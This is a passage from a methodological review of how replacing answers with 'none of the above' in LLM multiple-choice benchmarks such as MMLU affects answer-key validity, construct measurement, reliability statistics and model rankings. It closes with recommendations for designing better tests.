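Tam and colleagues describe suggestive parallels between people and models, but they took the human results from earlier studies that used different questions and didn't give people the altered MMLU questions. MMLU also includes professional subjects and questions with several defensible answers, so some of the gap between people and models could come from the test.

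Another difference is how often NOTA is correct. It was the right answer on about a quarter of the four-option NOTA questions in the Icelandic course and on a fifth of the NOTA questions in Little's trivia experiments. In many tests of language models, it is correct on every altered question. Students would soon notice this and start choosing it every time, but a model that answers each question in a separate conversation cannot detect the pattern. But a high proportion may also have the opposite effect. In the studies by Odegard and Koen and by Blendermann and colleagues, NOTA was correct on half of the NOTA questions, much more often than students would expect from ordinary exams, and Little suggests that this may be why participants avoided it.

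Incentives and feedback also differ. Pachai's students were taking a real exam, the Icelandic students got feedback that they could use on later questions, and Little's online workers were paid $3 regardless of their scores. A model usually gets neither marks nor feedback during a test. But it can answer both versions of a question without remembering the first, while researchers testing humans have to give the two versions to different people or at different times.

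Góral and colleagues came closer to a shared test by giving sums to both people and models, but the two groups had different instructions and neither had a NOTA option. A fair comparison would give both groups the same questions and instructions, with NOTA correct on some questions and wrong on others.

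## Whether the altered questions still measure the same ability

MMLU is designed to measure knowledge of 57 subjects. Replacing an answer with "none of the above" could make the test measure something else, such as willingness to reject all the other options. A drop in accuracy would then be poor evidence about how the model had answered the original questions.

An altered test measures the same construct only if the answers marked as correct are in fact correct and the questions call for the same knowledge as before. Its scores should also relate to outside measures, such as accuracy without options, at least as closely as the original scores did. Researchers often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of articles on language model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured its construct.

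### How many altered items have a wrong key

When "none of the above" replaces the best option in a single-best-answer question, the second-best option becomes the right answer but is still scored as wrong. Elhady and colleagues estimated how common these questions are by sampling 4,000 questions from four benchmarks. They classified a quarter of the sample by hand and had GPT-4o-mini label all of it. They then trained a small classifier on GPT-4o-mini's labels.

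| Benchmark | By hand | GPT-4o-mini | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.3% | 18.2% | 19.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12.3% | 13% | 14.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4% |
| TruthfulQA | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

If each benchmark supplied a quarter of the sample, each manual estimate is based on about 250 questions, and the MMLU figure could be off by about 5 points either way.

The classifier missed 1.1% of the single-best-answer items, or about 0.2% of all MMLU items, and NOTA replaces the key in about a quarter of those missed items. Elhady and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that 1.1% of their altered items could have a wrong key.

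By contrast, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check benchmarks against 19 rules for writing multiple-choice questions. The checks flagged more than one correct answer in 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items. MMLU-Pro's creators had used language models to write extra distractors, and some of these were correct. In one question, about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the keyed answer is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change". If "none of the above" replaced "zero", the distractor would still be correct.

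These percentages are rough. Across the 19 rules, the best single model agreed with human judges with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The problem is probably worse in medicine, where a clinician rejected 32 of the 100 questions that Bedi and colleagues altered. Because the sample is small, the true share of unsuitable questions could be from about 23% to 42%. This estimate also depends on one clinician's judgment.

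Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o apply their rules for suitable questions to all of MMLU except a set of moral scenarios, which they considered too subjective. It accepted 73% of questions in science, technology and mathematics, 57% in the humanities, 50% in the social sciences and 55% in other subjects. The rules therefore exclude 27% to 50% of questions, depending on the subject group, compared with the 17% of items that Elhady and colleagues would leave unaltered.

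It's hard to tell how well GPT-4o applied the rules. On a sample of 200 questions, Tam and colleagues report 72.4% agreement with human labels and a kappa of 0.82. These figures can't both be right for the same labels, because kappa is never higher than raw agreement. If 72.4% is correct, GPT-4o and people disagreed on more than a quarter of the sampled questions, so the screened set probably still contains some unsuitable ones.

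Heavy screening can also change what a test measures before anyone adds NOTA. For subjects that lost more than half of their questions, Tam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between models' scores on the full and screened sets. That accounts for only 37% of the variation in scores, though they take it as a sign that the screened set largely preserves the original benchmark.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues used the lightest filter, a script that removed questions whose options included phrases such as "all of the above". This left 95% of MMLU. The script can't detect that "an embryo" becomes the best answer once "a fetus" is removed. Almost all the psychology questions in their private entrance exam already offered "none of the other answers", which created another problem. The researchers deleted that option before replacing the correct answer, so the altered versions had three options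 and the originals had four.

### How much of a drop faulty items could cause

Suppose a share s of the altered items have a wrong key. If a model's accuracy on those items was a before the change and is b afterwards, they contribute

s × (a − b)

to its overall drop. The contribution is largest when the model got all of these items right before and gets them all wrong afterwards, which makes it equal to s. On an unscreened MMLU test where NOTA always replaces the key, faulty items could therefore cause a drop of up to about 17 points. On a four-option mixed test the limit is about 4 points, because NOTA replaces the key in only a quarter of the items.

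This matters for o3-mini, whose accuracy on the English MMLU fell from 89% to 65% in the experiment by Sánchez Salido and colleagues. If faulty items caused 17.3 points of the drop, only 6.7 points remain to be explained. On the sound items, o3-mini's accuracy would have fallen from about 87% to 79%. Elimination alone could lower a score of 87% to as little as 73%, so partial knowledge could then explain the rest of the drop. The earlier finding that o3-mini's score fell further than elimination can explain therefore depends on most of the items being sound.

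Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 86% to 40%. With the same allowance, it would have fallen from 83% to 48% on the sound items, still well below the 66% minimum for elimination.

The limit assumes that a model always chooses the runner-up when it becomes the best answer. Llama 3.3 70B apparently didn't always do so, since it scored about 42% on both the screened and the unscreened medical questions. If 32% of the unscreened questions were unsuitable and it had answered all of those incorrectly, it would have scored only about 29% on that set.

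A more discerning model could lose more accuracy, because it would choose "none of the above" only when no other option was defensible. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 26.5 points on Cocchieri and colleagues' medical questions. If 32% of those questions were unsuitable, they could in principle account for the whole drop.

### A stricter test or a different task

Even if the answer key has no errors, a question whose correct answer is "none of the above" requires more than the original. A model could answer a question about the chemical symbol for gold by recognising "Au" or finding it the most plausible symbol listed, but neither is enough once "none of the above" replaces "Au".

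The altered question can be seen as a stricter test of the same knowledge. Rejecting Ag, Fe and Cu still requires knowledge of chemistry, and anyone who fully knows the answer can get both versions right. People with partial knowledge lose marks, but a strict examiner might not want to reward partial knowledge anyway. Sánchez Salido and colleagues similarly argue that their method forces a model to verify every option.

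The altered questions are arguably a different task, because the answerer also needs a cutoff for deciding whether the best option is good enough. Tam and colleagues compare this to police line-ups, where witnesses tend to pick someone even if the culprit is absent. A witness who picks an innocent person may remember the culprit poorly, or may remember the culprit well but have too low a standard for identifying someone.

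The retraining experiment by Tam and colleagues supports this view. It showed that the keyed score can double without any apparent gain in knowledge, so the score must also depend on something else.

The pooled format of Eltahir and colleagues helps to separate the two demands. With five questions sharing a list of 20 options, a model has many more options to reject, but every answer is on the list, so it never has to decide that nothing is good enough. These are results for some of their 11 text models:

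| Model | Ordinary questions | Pooled options | NOTA correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86% | 75% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 69% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 67% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 47% | 62% |

For Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, NOTA lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as the larger list of pooled options did. Qwen2.5-7B came last of the 11 models on pooled options but fifth when NOTA was correct, largely because it readily chose NOTA. The two formats should rank models more similarly if both mainly measure how well a model rejects wrong options.

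The pooled format is an imperfect comparison because most of its extra options belong to other questions and may be easy to reject. Models chose one of the four options written for the question 82% to 97% of the time.

NOTA scores are also a poor predictor of whether a model will recognise that it can't answer. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared the models Jev and GPT-6 Sol on medical questions that offered both NOTA and "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose NOTA on 73.9% of the questions where NOTA was correct, and Jev did so on 53.9%. But when "I don't know" was correct, GPT-6 Sol chose it only 8.6% of the time and Jev 10.5%.

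A question whose correct answer is "none of the above" is a stricter test of the same knowledge only for models with a sensible cutoff for rejecting the other options. For other models, the score depends on both what they know and how readily they choose "none of the above".

### Discrimination and reliability

Tam and colleagues also assessed their altered questions with two statistics from exam research. The discrimination index of an item is

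D = (U − L) / N

The discrimination index is D = (U − L)/N, where U is the number of test-takers in the top-scoring 27% who get the item right, L is the number in the bottom 27% who do, and N is the size of each group. With 28 models, each group has about eight. If seven of the top eight and three of the bottom eight get an item right, D is (7 − 3)/8 = 0.5. Tam and colleagues consider values above 0.2 acceptable and values above 0.3 to 0.4 very good.

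The other statistic, KR-20, measures reliability, meaning how consistently the items on a test rank the same people:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/σ²)

In this formula, k is the number of items (not options), p is the share of test-takers who get an item right, and σ² is the variance of their total scores. The sum is of p(1 − p) over all items.

Suppose four models take a three-item test. Three of them get the first item right, two of those also get the second right, and one gets all three right. The values of p are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the sum of p(1 − p) is 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.625. The total scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which have a variance of 1.25. KR-20 is then 3/2 × (1 − 0.625/1.25) = 0.75. If success on one item were unrelated to success on the others, the variance of the totals would be about 0.625 and KR-20 would be about zero.

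These are the averages that Tam and colleagues found, with STEM standing for science, technology, engineering and mathematics:

| Subjects | D, original | D, keyed NOTA | D, distractor NOTA | KR-20, original | KR-20, keyed NOTA | KR-20, distractor NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 0.374 | 0.469 | 0.403 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Humanities | 0.305 | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Social sciences | 0.294 | 0.394 | 0.314 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
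| Other | 0.269 | 0.373 | 0.306 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Tam and colleagues conclude that NOTA improves discrimination and doesn't affect the test's reliability, except in the humanities, where reliability falls by a small but significant amount when NOTA is the correct answer.

The higher discrimination may only reflect greater difficulty. If 26 of the 28 models get an item right, at most two of the bottom eight can have failed it, so D can't exceed 0.25, whereas it can reach 1 on an item that half the models get right. Many of the original MMLU items were easy for these models, which left little room for discrimination.

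High reliability doesn't show that the altered questions still measure the same ability. Suppose 28 models that know nothing take a test of 100 items whose correct answer is always "none of the above" (NOTA). Half of the models always choose NOTA and the other half never do, so the test measures only a bias for or against that option. Half of the models get each item right (p = 0.5), so p(1 − p) sums to 25 across the items. The total scores are all either 100 or 0, with a variance of 2,500, and KR-20 is 100/99 × (1 − 25/2,500) = 1, the highest possible reliability. The discrimination index is also 1 for every item.

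Real models aren't this extreme, but a consistent tendency to choose or avoid NOTA would raise both statistics in the same way. The models' wide range of scores on the original questions, from 25% to 93%, also helps keep KR-20 high.

### Do NOTA scores agree with other measures?

If the altered test measured something completely different, it should rank models very differently from the original test. The correlations below, calculated from published scores, compare the two rankings. A value of 1 means the order is identical.

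| Experiment | Design | Models | Rank correlation with original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhady and colleagues | Mixed replacement, six benchmarks | 18 | 0.95 |
| Tam and colleagues | Keyed NOTA, screened MMLU | 28 | 0.92 |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | Keyed NOTA, English MMLU | 16 | 0.81 |
| Eltahir and colleagues | Keyed NOTA items only, QuALITY | 11 | 0.61 |

The order of models stayed mostly the same in Elhady and colleagues' test, although they write that it shuffles the ranking. But high correlations are easy to get when the models differ greatly in ability. Among the 12 strongest models that Tam and colleagues tested, the correlation is only 0.76, and people choosing a model usually want to compare the strongest ones.

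Model rankings would change somewhat even without NOTA. When Balepur and colleagues removed items with two or more writing errors from ordinary benchmarks, the new ranking of ten models correlated at 0.93 with the old one, compared with 0.99 when they removed the same number of items at random. A correlation of 0.92 is therefore not, by itself, a sign that the altered questions measure a different ability.

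The low correlation with ordinary accuracy on QuALITY (0.61) comes mostly from differences in how readily the models chose NOTA. Subtracting each model's rate of wrong NOTA choices from its rate of correct ones raises the correlation to 0.91.

Agreement with the original test can't show which test is better, because the original also rewards elimination. That requires an outside measure, most obviously the model's accuracy when it has to write its own answer. Studies disagree about how well even ordinary multiple-choice scores predict this accuracy. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that the rankings of several models changed significantly when they wrote free-text answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found, in a check of six models on one day's news questions, that removing the options lowered average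 accuracy from 86.9% to about 70% but mostly preserved the differences between models.

There seems to be no study designed to test whether NOTA scores predict free-text accuracy better than ordinary scores do. Raman and colleagues come closest. They chart reasoning models' scores with free-text answers, ordinary options and NOTA options, but don't calculate how well one score predicts another. The models also wrote a free-text answer before seeing the NOTA options, so their free-text and NOTA scores are not independent.

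The medical results of Cocchieri and colleagues include scores without any options, which allows a rough test. Across the eight models listed earlier, the ranking without options has a correlation of 0.93 with both the keyed NOTA ranking and the ordinary ranking. In this small sample, NOTA scores and ordinary scores predict equally well how models rank when they answer without options.

### How to design a better test

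Researchers should start by having someone who knows the subject check whether any option is still defensible once the correct answer is removed from each question. Language models can help with large benchmarks. Eltahir and colleagues had three models look for other options that also answered the question, and flagged the 7.5% of questions where at least two models found one. They then reported results with and without the groups of questions that contained a flagged one, so readers can see how much the doubtful questions affect the results.

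Each item should appear both with NOTA as the correct answer and with NOTA as a distractor, because a test where NOTA is always correct can reward a model for choosing it too often. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) added NOTA to 70 diagnostic cases, 18 of which didn't list the right diagnosis. A model called Laya did best on those 18, choosing NOTA in 9 of them, compared with 4 for GPT-6 Luna and 3 for Microsoft-Decision-1. But Laya also chose NOTA in 32 of the 52 cases that did list the right diagnosis, while Microsoft-Decision-1 did so twice and GPT-6 Luna never did.

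NOTA should be the correct answer in about one in k of the items that include it, where k is the number of options, so that always choosing it does no better than chance. A small test will then have few items where NOTA is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model both versions of every item and weighting the scores afterwards. For a four-option item, the version where NOTA is wrong should count three times as much as the version where it is correct.

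The instructions should be the same for the original and altered items. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the prompt for altered items includes a hint that one option indicates a missing answer or insufficient information. This hint could make the model more likely to choose that option, which would make it hard to separate the hint's effect from the effect of changing the item.

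Researchers should also report how often each model chose NOTA when it was the correct answer and when it wasn't. Including some items whose distractors come from unrelated questions would help, because a model that fails to choose NOTA even when every other option is absurd probably has trouble with the phrase or the format, not the subject.

Finally, the model should answer in free text all the questions that make sense without options. Wrong answer keys can also distort this comparison. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found defects in 19 of 67 question templates. Removing the defective templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points when models computed their answers with code, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from options. Unchecked keys would therefore have made the models look more dependent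 on the options than they were.

The free-text answers are most useful when researchers compare them with the NOTA answers item by item. If a model writes "Au" in free text but chooses Ag when Au is missing from the list, its mistake doesn't come from not knowing the symbol for gold. If it chooses NOTA correctly but can't write "Au", its free-text answer and its choice on the distractor version would help show whether it eliminated the other symbols, guessed, or reached the right answer through a mistake.
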